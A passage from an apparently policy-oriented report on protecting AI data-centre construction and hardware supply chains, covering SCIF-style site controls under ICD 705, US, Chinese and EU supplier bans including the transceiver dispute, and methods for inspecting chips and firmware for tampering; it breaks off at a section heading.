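Random selection does much more against an attempt to bug a particular room. Suppose that builders also hang panels from a batch of 1,000 in random order, and that the conference room needs ten. One doctored panel then has a 1 per cent chance of reaching that room. For an even chance, an intelligence service would have to doctor about 67 panels, which takes more work and leaves more evidence. If staff cut open 20 randomly chosen leftover panels, and doing so reveals any tampering, they would have about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 67. With only ten doctored panels, the chance of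 finding one would fall to 18 per cent, but the chance of a device reaching the conference room would be just 10 per cent.

Buying unannounced from the shelf works in a similar way. If a hostile service controls one of three local suppliers, a buyer who chooses at random has a one in three chance of picking it each time, and a more than 99 per cent chance of picking it at least once in 12 purchases. The protection comes mainly from buying goods already in stock, because the service would have to tamper with them without knowing who will buy them, and many of its devices would go to other customers.

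### The final inspection

Before anyone uses a new SCIF in a Category I country, specialists must search it for hidden listening devices. They must search it again after a renovation that costs at least half as much as replacing the room. In Category II and III countries, the accrediting official decides whether to order a search. But any overseas project that turns uncontrolled space into a SCIF needs a search, and builders must strip that space as far as possible before they start. A project without a search must have a plan for dealing with technical threats, based on a physical inspection.

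The accrediting official can grant interim approval after a successful inspection, while some paperwork is still outstanding. Brown and colleagues say that computers and furniture are installed at this stage. An AI data centre could seek interim approval one hall at a time, so that one late document wouldn't delay the whole campus.

ICD 705 deliberately puts the search last, as a backup to controls that should already have kept bugs out. In Moscow, the Americans had relied on finding the bugs after they were planted.

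### From one room to a gigawatt campus

There are few public figures on what these measures cost. Fisher writes that a room built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as ordinary office space. According to Cushman & Wakefield, planning, building and getting approval usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Neither figure comes from an audit. The auditors' estimates for the Moscow embassy were for salvaging a bugged building, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary project. Fisher's multiple probably overstates the extra cost for a data hall, because most of the money there goes on chips, power and cooling, which cost the same in a more secure building.

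The watchers would be harder to scale up. ICD 705 sets no ratio of watchers to workers, so the manager decides case by case. A campus with 8,000 builders, as at Abilene, would need 200 to 400 watchers at the American ratio in Moscow of one for every 20 to 40 workers. That ratio failed, so the Soviet ratio in Washington, about 30 watchers for 100 workers, may be a better guide. It would require 2,400 watchers. If each cost $200,000 a year, they would cost $480 million a year, or almost $1 billion over a two-year project. That is less than 2 per cent of the budget of a $53 billion campus such as the one in Shackelford County. The bigger problem is finding 2,400 people who understand construction and surveillance and hold Top Secret clearances. A private owner can't request those clearances for them.

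Gate searches are easier. If guards search one worker in 20 each morning and each search takes five minutes, they need about 33 hours of labour a day, which is little for a site of that size. Someone who brings in a forbidden item once has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a search, but someone who does it every day for 30 days has a 79 per cent chance of being searched at least once. Random searches are therefore better at stopping routine theft than at stopping a single delivery. Searching everybody would catch more, but it would take more than 650 hours of guards' time a day, and the builders would lose as much time again in the queues.

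A delay in approving a finished campus could cost more than guarding the site. At an 8 per cent annual cost of capital, leaving a $53 billion campus idle for three months would cost about $1 billion. An owner that copies ICD 705 should therefore inspect each area while the walls are still open.

The design rules for SCIFs also suit offices better than data halls. A SCIF should have as few openings as possible, and its electricity should enter at a single point. Ducts and vents larger than 96 square inches (just under ten inches square) that open through the outer wall need bars or grilles, unless they are very narrow or have suitable baffles. A data hall needs large pipes or ducts to carry away heat, and usually takes power by more than one path so that a single fault can't stop it. Bars on a duct are cheap to include at the drawing stage. According to the 2010 standard, shielding a room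 against stray radio signals costs significantly more after construction than during it. An owner that hopes to rent a hall to an intelligence agency should settle these questions before construction starts.

Some of the rules on materials would scale well because wallboard, cable and pipe are interchangeable, but large transformers are not. The manufacturer often builds them to order, knows the customer's name and may need a year or more to deliver them, so nobody can buy one off the shelf without notice. An owner with several campuses could still order identical transformers for all of them and decide at random which goes where. This would make it harder to sabotage a particular site, but no harder to sabotage the owner's sites in general.

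The rule on lost custody would be hard to apply to AI servers, because a lorry-load can be worth millions of dollars. Throwing away a lorry-load of plasterboard because the escort stopped watching it is a minor expense by comparison. A private owner would almost certainly test the servers rather than discard them, and would need a way to do so.

ICD 705 treats the United States as fairly safe and applies its strictest material rules to foreign sites. That made sense for intelligence offices built largely from American products, but an AI campus in Texas may depend on Chinese-made electrical equipment, so its owner would learn more from the overseas chapters than from the domestic one. Even the overseas chapters exempt rooftop equipment from the material rules if it doesn't penetrate the SCIF. That exemption is harmless for a room full of documents, but a data centre may depend on cooling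 equipment on its roof.

### Cheaper partial versions

ICD 705 already relaxes some requirements for sites with layered security. A fenced compound with controlled gates, or a building with its own access controls and alarms, can count as "security in depth" if the accrediting official agrees. Inside the United States, this allows lighter construction and gives guards up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, where they might otherwise have five. Most large campuses will have a fence and a gate anyway, so running them properly could give an owner part of the benefit of a fortified room.

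The simplest way to save money is to guard a smaller area. An owner could treat the data halls, network rooms and control rooms as a separate site inside the campus, with its own fence, list of workers and materials store. If only 400 of the 8,000 builders worked there at a time, even the Soviet ratio would require just 120 watchers, at about $24 million a year. That number of builders is optimistic for the months when electricians fill the halls, but the owner could open one hall to workers at a time. ICD 705 similarly allows a barrier to replace specially cleared escorts during a renovation if it separates the builders from the working SCIF.

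| Partial version | Main benefit | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls on data halls, network rooms and control rooms only | Protects model weights and control systems | Power and cooling equipment elsewhere on the site |
| A vetted crew to close walls, after an inspector has photographed them | Makes it harder to hide a device during construction | Devices sealed inside parts before delivery |
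| Random choice of wallboard, cable and other common goods | Makes it harder to aim a device at one room | Tampering with a whole batch, and anything made to order |
| Locked, alarmed storage for inspected goods | Prevents swaps on site | Tampering at the factory |
| A small SCIF for classified work only | Protects secret conversations and documents | The rest of the campus |

Protecting only the data halls does little against sabotage, so the cooling equipment outside needs at least a solid barrier and cameras. ICD 705 does not require photographs of the walls during construction, but they are cheap, and later inspectors can compare them with the finished wall.

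The Pentagon is trying to spare companies that only occasionally need a secure room from having to build one, because the time and money required keep smaller suppliers out of classified work. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, describes a plan, announced in September, to place about 50 mobile SCIFs at military installations and industry sites across the country. A company still needs its own clearance to perform a classified contract, according to Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026). An AI company could use a mobile SCIF to discuss a secret contract or receive a classified warning, but its model weights would stay in the data hall.

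Private owners can also buy prefabricated secure rooms, though the specifications warn that makers' claims to meet SCIF standards "may not be accurate". An owner without an accrediting official should have an independent specialist test the room before relying on it.

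## Banning suppliers and components

Guards and vetted workers can't protect a site from equipment that its own maker has compromised, so governments ban some equipment. Some bans name companies. For example, the United States restricts telecoms equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, wherever Huawei makes it. Other bans cover all foreign-made products of one type, such as drones. A government needs a case against a company to ban it by name, and the company may still sell through a subsidiary or under another firm's brand. A category ban is harder to get around, but it also shuts out harmless manufacturers in friendly countries.

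### Where each ban takes effect

A ban can stop the government from buying a product, stop anyone from importing or selling it, or stop owners from using it. The table shows the scope of the main American bans.

| Ban | What it covers | What it stops | Effect on a private AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Telecoms and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Federal purchases, and federal contracts with companies that use the equipment | Applies if the company using the equipment also has a federal contract |
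| Section 5949 | Chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | Federal purchases from December 2027 | None, unless it sells to the government |
| Covered List, named companies | Certain equipment from Huawei and others, and devices containing their components | Authorisation of new models for sale | Narrows what the owner can buy |
| Covered List, categories | Foreign-made drones, home routers, some inverters and mobile robots | Authorisation of new models for sale | Narrows what the owner can buy |
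| Commerce Department orders | Whatever the order names | Can stop use and force removal | Applies if an order names a supplier |

Most bans leave installed equipment in place, which is cheaper for owners but keeps any compromised device in use. Orders to remove equipment are rare. The Commerce Department published one on 27 November 2026 against RETN, a telecoms company that calls itself a "Eurasian network" and has cables running through Russia. From 1 January 2027, RETN must dismantle all the equipment it has supplied to or installed in American networks, according to UA.News' *US orders RETN to cease operations in networks*. An owner who relied on such a supplier would have about a month to find another.

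### Section 889

Since August 2019, Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 has barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. It also bars them from buying video and telecoms equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua for public safety, guarding government buildings, watching critical infrastructure or other national security uses.

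The second part of Section 889, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from signing contracts with companies that use this equipment as an essential part of their systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the federal work. A cloud company that hosts government data in Virginia could lose its federal business by running Huawei switches in a commercial data hall in Texas. Because the largest cloud companies all sell to the government, this is one of the few purchasing rules that affect privately built data centres. It doesn't bind subcontractors, so a subcontractor that installs cooling pipes can use Hikvision cameras in its own yard.

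### Section 5949 and Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act extends the purchasing ban to chips. It covers the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and their affiliates, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026). The government can add more companies. From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that contain these companies' chips.

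The FAR Council, which writes the purchasing rules that federal agencies share, set out the details in a proposed rule of February 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). For critical systems, the ban would also cover products that merely work with a device containing a banned chip, such as a ground station that controls a drone with such a chip inside.

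Bidders would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips come from, then certify the result. They could consult a Commerce Department website and their suppliers' statements, so they would not have to open their products to inspect the chips. A contractor that later found or suspected a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although Congress had allowed up to 60 days. Contractors that reported promptly would be protected from civil liability for chips in other companies' products. This protection is sensible because fear of punishment would give contractors a reason not to look for banned chips.

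The rule has no exemption for small purchases, so it would cover a cheap power adapter as well as a supercomputer. Agencies could still keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source would have an extra year, until 23 December 2028, and an agency head could grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The government estimates the cost at $530 million in the first year and about $1.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it borne by contractors and other companies. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars agencies spend on contracts each year, but some companies warned that banned chips can enter a product at almost any stage of manufacture.

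The proposed chip ban covers only what contractors supply to the government. Lawyers were initially unsure whether it would also cover what contractors use themselves, as Section 889 does, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban*. Under the proposed rule, a cloud company could sell the Pentagon a service free of CXMT memory and still use servers containing it in its commercial data halls. Federal contractors and subcontractors that design chips with American technology and also buy from the banned chipmakers would have to tell their non-government customers when a product contains a banned chip.

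### The Covered List

The Covered List affects private buyers more than the purchasing bans do, because almost any device that emits radio energy, even unintentionally, needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. Once a product is on the list, companies can't import or market new models, or use FCC subsidies to buy or run them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

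The FCC maintains the Covered List but doesn't choose what goes on it. Congress or national security agencies decide that a product poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must then add it. So a company that disagrees has to challenge the agencies' decision, as Mondaq's *FCC “Covered List”监管升级* (2026), an analysis for Chinese exporters, points out.

Until late 2025 the list named particular companies. Its entries for Huawei and ZTE cover all their telecoms and video surveillance equipment, while those for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera apply only to sensitive uses. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC's definition of one of those uses, the surveillance of critical infrastructure, was "unjustifiably broad", and the FCC adopted a new one in July 2026. Because these restrictions depend on use, the same camera model could be acceptable in a shop but off limits in a data centre that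 counts as critical infrastructure.

In December 2025 the government began adding whole categories of foreign-made products.

| Category | Added | What it includes | Where a chip plant or AI data centre might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical parts | December 2025 | Most foreign-made drones, but not toys | Surveys and security patrols |
| Routers | March 2026 | Models for homes and small offices, but not industrial or enterprise equipment | Temporary site offices |
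| Power inverters | July 2026 | Models that run in parallel with the grid and have a remote connection | Solar panels and battery storage |
| Advanced robots | July 2026 | Mobile, networked robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kg), but not fixed industrial robots | Automated vehicles that carry materials |

The categories are "country-agnostic" on paper but are widely understood to target China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Under the general test, a product is foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 per cent of its component costs. Officials borrowed this test from the Buy American standard, which comes from a law unrelated to espionage.

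None of these categories covers the large switches and routers inside an AI data centre. The inverter category comes closest to covering the building's critical equipment, because a foreign-controlled inverter could in theory disrupt the power supply.

### Conditional approvals and older models

A manufacturer in one of the banned categories can ask the Pentagon or, for some products, the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. According to Mondaq's analysis, the application must disclose the company's ultimate owners, the nationalities of its directors and executives, and any ties to foreign governments. It must also list parts and their origins, identify those with only one supplier, and include a plan for making the product in the United States, with dates and promised spending.

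Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had approvals by late November 2026, and that the average review took 24 days, down from 40. Together the companies had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, or about $62 million and 66 jobs each. Each review covers a company's full supply chain, yet the average one takes about a tenth as long as a Top Secret clearance for an American contractor.

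Models that the FCC authorised before a ban can stay on sale, but the manufacturer must keep making them exactly as before. This rule would have blocked security updates for older routers and drones, because the FCC treats some software updates as changes to the product. The FCC has waived the rule for many such updates until January 2029 and proposes to make the waiver permanent. It has also given some companies a year to replace hardware parts that are in short supply.

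In October 2026 the FCC gave Intel one of these hardware waivers, which let it modify the automated vehicles in its factories for a year, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). It was the first such waiver for robots. The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, so other chipmakers can't easily tell whether they would qualify.

The FCC has a process for stopping further imports of models it has already authorised from companies named on its Covered List, and in June 2026 it said it was barring more Chinese networking gear, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026). Owners can generally keep using the equipment they have. The FCC has also asked whether authorisations should expire, perhaps after ten years, which would let it regularly review old equipment.

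### Counting where engineers designed a product

Moving a factory to the United States may not be enough to avoid a ban. The decision behind the router ban already treats a router as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design and development, took place abroad, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Routers* (2026). In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether to include design in a general definition of foreign production. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC asks whether employing even one foreign-based designer should make a device foreign.

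There is a reasonable security argument for looking at design, because whoever writes a device's firmware (its built-in software) can hide malicious code in it wherever the factory is. But a test based on location is crude, because it would treat a design team in Taiwan or Germany like one in Beijing and would miss a spy on a team in California. Mondaq's analysis for exporters objects that companies routinely spread research across countries and that the place of design has no direct link to risk. Comments on the proposal closed in September, and it was still pending in November.

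### The component rule

A company can easily evade a ban on its finished products if it can still sell its chips to other device makers. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a named company on the Covered List, if it would have refused the same device from that company. A logic-bearing component is roughly any part that uses digital techniques and runs faster than 9,000 cycles per second. This includes almost every modern chip but excludes brackets, cables, simple resistors and bare motors.

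The FCC gives baseboard management controllers as an example of a logic-bearing component. These small chips monitor and control a server even when it is switched off, so a compromised one could do a lot of damage. The rule would clearly bar a telecoms switch with a Huawei-made controller inside. It is less clear whether the rule would bar a server or cooling unit with the same part, because the Huawei entry covers telecoms and video surveillance equipment.

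On 22 October the FCC announced the first two products it had barred under the rule, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The Legal 500 points out that manufacturers have no complete list of the companies whose parts they must avoid. The Covered List includes the subsidiaries and affiliates of the companies it names, but the list of affiliates that Huawei filed with the FCC in 2023, and has never updated, left out HiSilicon, one of its best-known subsidiaries. Small device makers will therefore struggle to identify the obscure ones.

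The component rule doesn't cover software or firmware, and it doesn't apply to companies merely because they make foreign routers or drones. The FCC declined to ban parts from every company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, citing practical problems and a lack of evidence in the comments it received. A Chinese supplier that no official has named can therefore still sell chips for American devices.

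### The fight over optical transceivers

An optical transceiver is a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back, so that servers can exchange data over glass fibre. AI data centres need them, in some cases millions, because their chips constantly pass data between racks. Chinese companies have two-thirds of the world market, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Business Times' *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*. One of them, Zhongji Innolight, has about 27 per cent of the data-centre transceiver market, Electronics360 reported. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Innolight denied the connection.

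In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was preparing to ban imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. Officials wanted the ban in force before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). They feared that China could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service.

The public evidence shows that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has found one. Two Hudson Institute scholars, David Feith and Michael Sobolik, told the FCC that transceivers were among the components an adversary could exploit and that the risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers". The FCC argues that logic-bearing parts run firmware beneath the main operating system, where antivirus software rarely checks. The real attacks it cites involved other equipment. In one, hackers remotely wiped satellite modems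 in Europe in 2022 without the manufacturer's help. Secret intelligence may contain more evidence, but nobody outside the government can judge it.

Sabotage is a more plausible danger than theft. A module that copied data would have to send it out through the owner's network, where monitoring might catch it, and encryption would make the copy useless. A module that stopped working on command would not need to send anything. Suppose a campus has one million transceivers, 27 per cent come from one supplier, and all of those fail on the same day. If the owner had 270,000 spares from other suppliers, replacing the failed modules at five minutes each would take 22,500 hours of work, or about 28 eight-hour shifts for 100 technicians. An owner could reduce the damage without a ban by mixing suppliers within each part of the network.

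Companies say a ban would do more damage than it prevented. Microsoft, which has 35 American data centres under construction and 134 more planned, and other companies met White House officials to warn of shortages. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, said a ban could "arguably grind" the data-centre rollout to a halt, because AI chips would sit idle without transceivers to connect them. Companies have reportedly warned that full compliance could take up to a decade.

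Those warnings are probably exaggerated if the ban covers only new models. The Chinese modules that data centres buy today could stay on sale, which is why Mondaq's analysis predicts little effect on orders already in progress. The shortage would come later, as faster generations replace the current ones, and it could be serious. Two American companies, Coherent and Lumentum, make competing products but lack the capacity to replace the Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Lumentum expects world demand for optical chips to grow by up to 85 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026). At that rate demand would rise almost twelvefold in four years, and the leading suppliers already have orders into 2028.

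One compromise would ban only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits of data per second. Morgan Stanley told clients in October that manufacturers don't expect to produce these in volume until 2028, with widespread installation following in 2029. American companies would have about two years to expand, and the ban would barely affect data centres now under construction. But the threshold makes little sense as a security measure on its own. If a Chinese module is dangerous at 3.2 terabits, a slower one with the same firmware is too, and owners could keep installing those for years.

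The effect of a ban would also depend on how the government defines "Chinese". According to I-Connect007, officials could go by a company's nationality, its presence on the Covered List or the location of its factory. If they named Innolight, it could not avoid the ban by moving production, and the component rule could also cover switches sold with its modules inside. If they instead banned all foreign-made modules, as they did with routers, the component rule would not apply to Innolight, but Coherent and Lumentum might need conditional approvals for modules from their own factories in Asia.

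China could retaliate by restricting indium phosphide, which is used to make many of the lasers inside transceivers. Since February 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a government licence to sell it abroad. If Beijing slowed those licences down, the American companies meant to replace Chinese suppliers would be among the first to suffer. China has not said it would do this. But in November 2026, after the FCC voted to stop several Chinese telecoms companies from obtaining American phone numbers directly, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the vote went against agreements between the two countries' leaders, according to BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (2026).

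By the start of December 2026 the FCC had not announced a transceiver ban. In September a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a narrower bill that would bar Chinese transceivers from sensitive government systems but not from private data centres. Chinese suppliers don't seem discouraged. Yuanjie, which makes laser chips for transceivers, announced its fourth expansion of the year, and its revenue for the first nine months more than quadrupled from a year earlier.

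### How China and the European Union exclude suppliers

China excludes American technology mostly through funding and approvals, often without publishing a rule. In May 2023 its internet regulator said that memory chips from the American company Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete were to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Requiring removal is stricter than most American bans, which leave installed equipment in place. Data centres with only private funding could apparently still buy foreign chips.

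China's regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged hidden access in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. China published no proof, and the United States has also published none about transceivers.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that before companies could build or expand a chip plant, Chinese officials expected them to show that at least half the equipment for the new capacity would be Chinese. Officials reportedly made allowances for advanced production lines where Chinese tools weren't good enough. This exception suggests that the main aim was to create customers for Chinese toolmakers, since a security rule would be strictest for the most advanced plants.

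The European Union has left most of these decisions to its member states. Its 2020 guidelines on 5G mobile networks advised them to restrict high-risk suppliers, but by June 2023 only ten had done so. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers from countries of concern and restrict them across 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure. Mobile operators would have three years to remove key components from listed suppliers, a much more realistic deadline than the month RETN's customers received. Like Section 889, the law would name suppliers, but it would cover private operators and equipment already in use.

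### Security or industrial policy

Critics say the American bans on product categories are government support for domestic manufacturers presented as security policy. Much of the evidence supports them. A manufacturer can't get a conditional approval without a plan to build in the United States, and Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has praised the Covered List for a "surge in investment in American manufacturing". According to a Russian news report, *Раньше роутеры выпускали в Китае, а сейчас будут в США* (2026), the FCC reported that no company made routers in the United States in 2025 and that more than ten now plan to. The clearest example is the Pentagon's decision in August 2026 that certain foreign-produced inverters posed no unacceptable risk if they qualified for a tax credit that rewards domestic production.

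The router ban also fits poorly with the attacks that officials used to justify it. The decision cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that reached American infrastructure through home and office routers. The Justice Department said in 2024 that most of the routers in that network were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. The hackers used known flaws and did not need anyone to tamper with the routers during manufacture. Requiring manufacturers to keep old routers updated would have addressed that problem more directly than regulating where they assemble new ones.

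Supporters of the bans can answer that depending on a rival for essential parts is itself a security risk. An AI data centre that can get replacement transceivers only from China could stay offline for as long as Beijing wished, even if none of the parts had been tampered with. Harris and Harris made the same point about transformers and other power equipment. American factories also can't compete for long against larger Chinese rivals without guaranteed customers, so it is hard to separate security from protecting American industry.

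TP-Link's case suggests that US officials consider a router maker's ownership as well as its plans to manufacture in the country. The company was founded in China in 1996 but is now based in California and says it has separated from the Chinese business. It plans to have a contractor assemble new routers in Mississippi, a more definite public commitment than several rivals have made. Yet those rivals have conditional approvals and TP-Link doesn't, according to UA.News' *TP-Link denied approval for new Wi-Fi 8 routers in the US*.

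Bans on named companies have a stronger security case than bans on whole product categories, because they depend on who controls the supplier, and a company can't escape them by moving its factory. Category bans make more sense where the danger is a shortage. They would be easier to defend if the government readmitted any product that passed an independent inspection, whatever its country of origin. Badgi (2026) notes in *The FCC Covered List* that the list now restricts entire categories of foreign technology, so more and more of the suppliers it shuts out have never been accused of anything.

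## Inspecting the parts that are allowed in

A part can be legal to buy and still be unsafe. The bans depend mostly on who made a product and where, so they don't stop someone from tampering with approved servers in transit, or a bribed engineer from altering a controller in a friendly country. The buyer has to detect such changes.

The main difficulty is the number of parts. Laboratories can take a chip apart and find hidden circuits with high confidence, but this takes days to weeks per device, so they examine only small samples (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*). Ordinary acceptance tests are fast enough for every part, but they only confirm that the part does its job, so they can miss a tampered part that works normally until somebody triggers it.

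### Paperwork and seals

A bill of materials lists every part in a product, with its maker and origin. It is easy to request, and buyers can use it to find a banned chip inside a server or discover that three supposedly independent power supplies share one control board. But suppliers may not know what their own suppliers used, or may lie. Even an accurate list may not show that someone has tampered with a part. Buyers can at least open a few units and compare the contents with the list.

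Numbered seals, factory photographs and trackers protect a shipment between the factory and the site. They can't reveal anything that happened before the factory closed the box, and a skilled thief or spy may be able to replace a seal. The best-documented case comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014, which described the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance tools and putting on a new factory seal. A customer who checked only the seal would not have noticed the tampering.

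A chipmaker can also build tamper protection into the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would disable themselves in response to tampering, for example by blowing internal fuses. This protection would be much harder to fake than a sticker, but a rough journey or a faulty sensor might also destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

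### Comparison with a trusted sample

A buyer with one trusted unit can compare the others with it by weight, photograph, X-ray image or electrical behaviour. This works well against counterfeits and crude additions, but it fails if the maker altered every unit, because the trusted unit then has the same alteration. Makers also change parts for innocent reasons, such as switching to a cheaper capacitor, so many differences will not be signs of tampering.

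Germany's federal office for information security commissioned a test of how well inspection works on circuit boards. IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) reports that researchers hid extra chips under ordinary components on a laptop's main board, then looked for them as a customer might on delivery. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope, or even on an X-ray, because the board has so many metal layers. Solder points and extra tracks could reveal them, but the researchers found a way to connect them that made them almost invisible. The researchers knew what to look for, so a busy goods-in department would presumably do worse.

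### Firmware checks at start-up

Many servers check their firmware every time they start. A small security chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware and compares it with the approved one, and the server can refuse to start if the two differ. Some servers can also send the owner a signed report of the result, called attestation. Once in place, these checks cost almost nothing per machine, and they cover every server rather than a sample. They are good at catching firmware replaced in transit or during a repair.

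Start-up checks can't catch malicious code that the manufacturer approved. Hackers who had broken into SolarWinds, an American software company, hid their code in a 2020 software update that carried the company's valid signature. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. A start-up check would likewise accept any firmware with a genuine signature.

The owner also has to trust the security chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building on OpenTitan and Caliptra, two security-chip designs that anyone can examine. But a public design shows only what the chip should contain, so somebody still has to check what the factory made.

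### Photographing finished chips

A team in Bochum, Germany, tested whether it could detect malicious circuits by comparing photographs of chips with their designs. It posted the study in 2022 and presented it in May 2023. The team had four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre technology, and their original design files. It could not add malicious circuits to finished chips, so it made small changes to the design files instead. Colleagues looked for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

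The researchers ground and etched the chips, took thousands of electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the design. A standard cell is a small block of transistors that performs one logical operation. The method found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The method also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. About one in 15 flagged cells had actually been changed, but a person can check all 537 by hand.

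The university suggested that cleaner samples and better microscopes might have caught the last three. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to check this. They measured how similar cells with different functions look, on a scale where 1 means the images show no difference.

| Chip generation | Changes missed in the first study | Average similarity between cells | Pairs of cells that look identical |
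|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |

Their improved software found all 40 of the original changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But no software could tell apart the pairs of cells that look identical in these images. Most of those pairs have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. In a simulation of a small processor, the researchers swapped two or three such cells, which gave every program powers meant only for the operating system. A tester who tried to use those powers would notice, though the researchers think a more careful attacker could add a hidden trigger.

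Designers can prevent this by using software to list the lookalike cells in advance and leaving them out of sensitive chips, with little loss of speed or space. The buyer of a finished chip can only ask whether the designer did so.

Both studies assume that the original design contained nothing malicious and that the attacker only swapped one standard cell for another. An attacker inside the factory could instead alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary images may not show.

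### Why the newest AI chips are harder to check

Nvidia's H100, already several years old, has 80 billion transistors. If only a tenth of them sit in standard cells of about ten transistors each, the chip has 800 million such cells, and the software would raise about 270,000 false alarms at the Bochum team's error rate. The H100's features are also much smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip, so a speck of dust covers more of them. The table suggests that lookalike cells may be more common on newer chips, but four chips are too few to establish a trend.

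Taking a chip apart destroys it, so a buyer would prefer an X-ray. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) write in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house X-ray imaging of details below 500 nanometres. Particle accelerators called synchrotrons can show details of 4 nanometres, but a factory can't send its daily output to one. The NIST researchers greatly sped up a laboratory machine, which scanned a patch of about 25 by 10 micrometres in ten hours and could probably have done it in two. At two hours a patch, one machine would need more than 700 years to scan an H100. The test chip was also a much older type, and the researchers had to thin it first.

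Packaging makes inspection harder. An AI chip usually sits beside stacks of memory on a shared base full of fine wiring. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that in-line X-rays can't properly resolve some of that wiring, and that the large metal bumps underneath distort the image. Some of the newest chips also carry their power lines on the back, the side the Bochum team photographed.

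Data-centre owners can't compare chips with the intended design themselves, because chip designers don't give customers the design files. Only a company such as Nvidia, or a government with its cooperation, could do that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors check a small number of randomly chosen chips against the design. Sampling works well against tampering with the factory's masks, the templates for printing circuits, because every chip from an altered mask has the same change and one good inspection could find it. It is expensive when only a few chips have been altered. If 1 per cent of a large order were bad, the buyer would have to inspect and destroy about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including one, which would cost $9 million at $30,000 a chip. Random selection mainly stops an attacker from targeting a particular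 place, as it does with the wall panels at a secure site.

### Monitoring in use

Owners can also watch how equipment behaves after they install it. Network monitoring can catch a server that sends data to an unexpected address, but it misses data sent over a part's own cellular radio, so a careful owner also sweeps for radio signals. Thummala and colleagues propose measuring the power a microcontroller draws while running a standard task. Software learns the normal pattern from good units and flags units that differ, without needing a sample of any particular attack.

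A flag doesn't show what is wrong, and ageing or normal variation between chips can also cause one. A dormant circuit may draw too little power to be detected.

### The Pentagon's trusted suppliers

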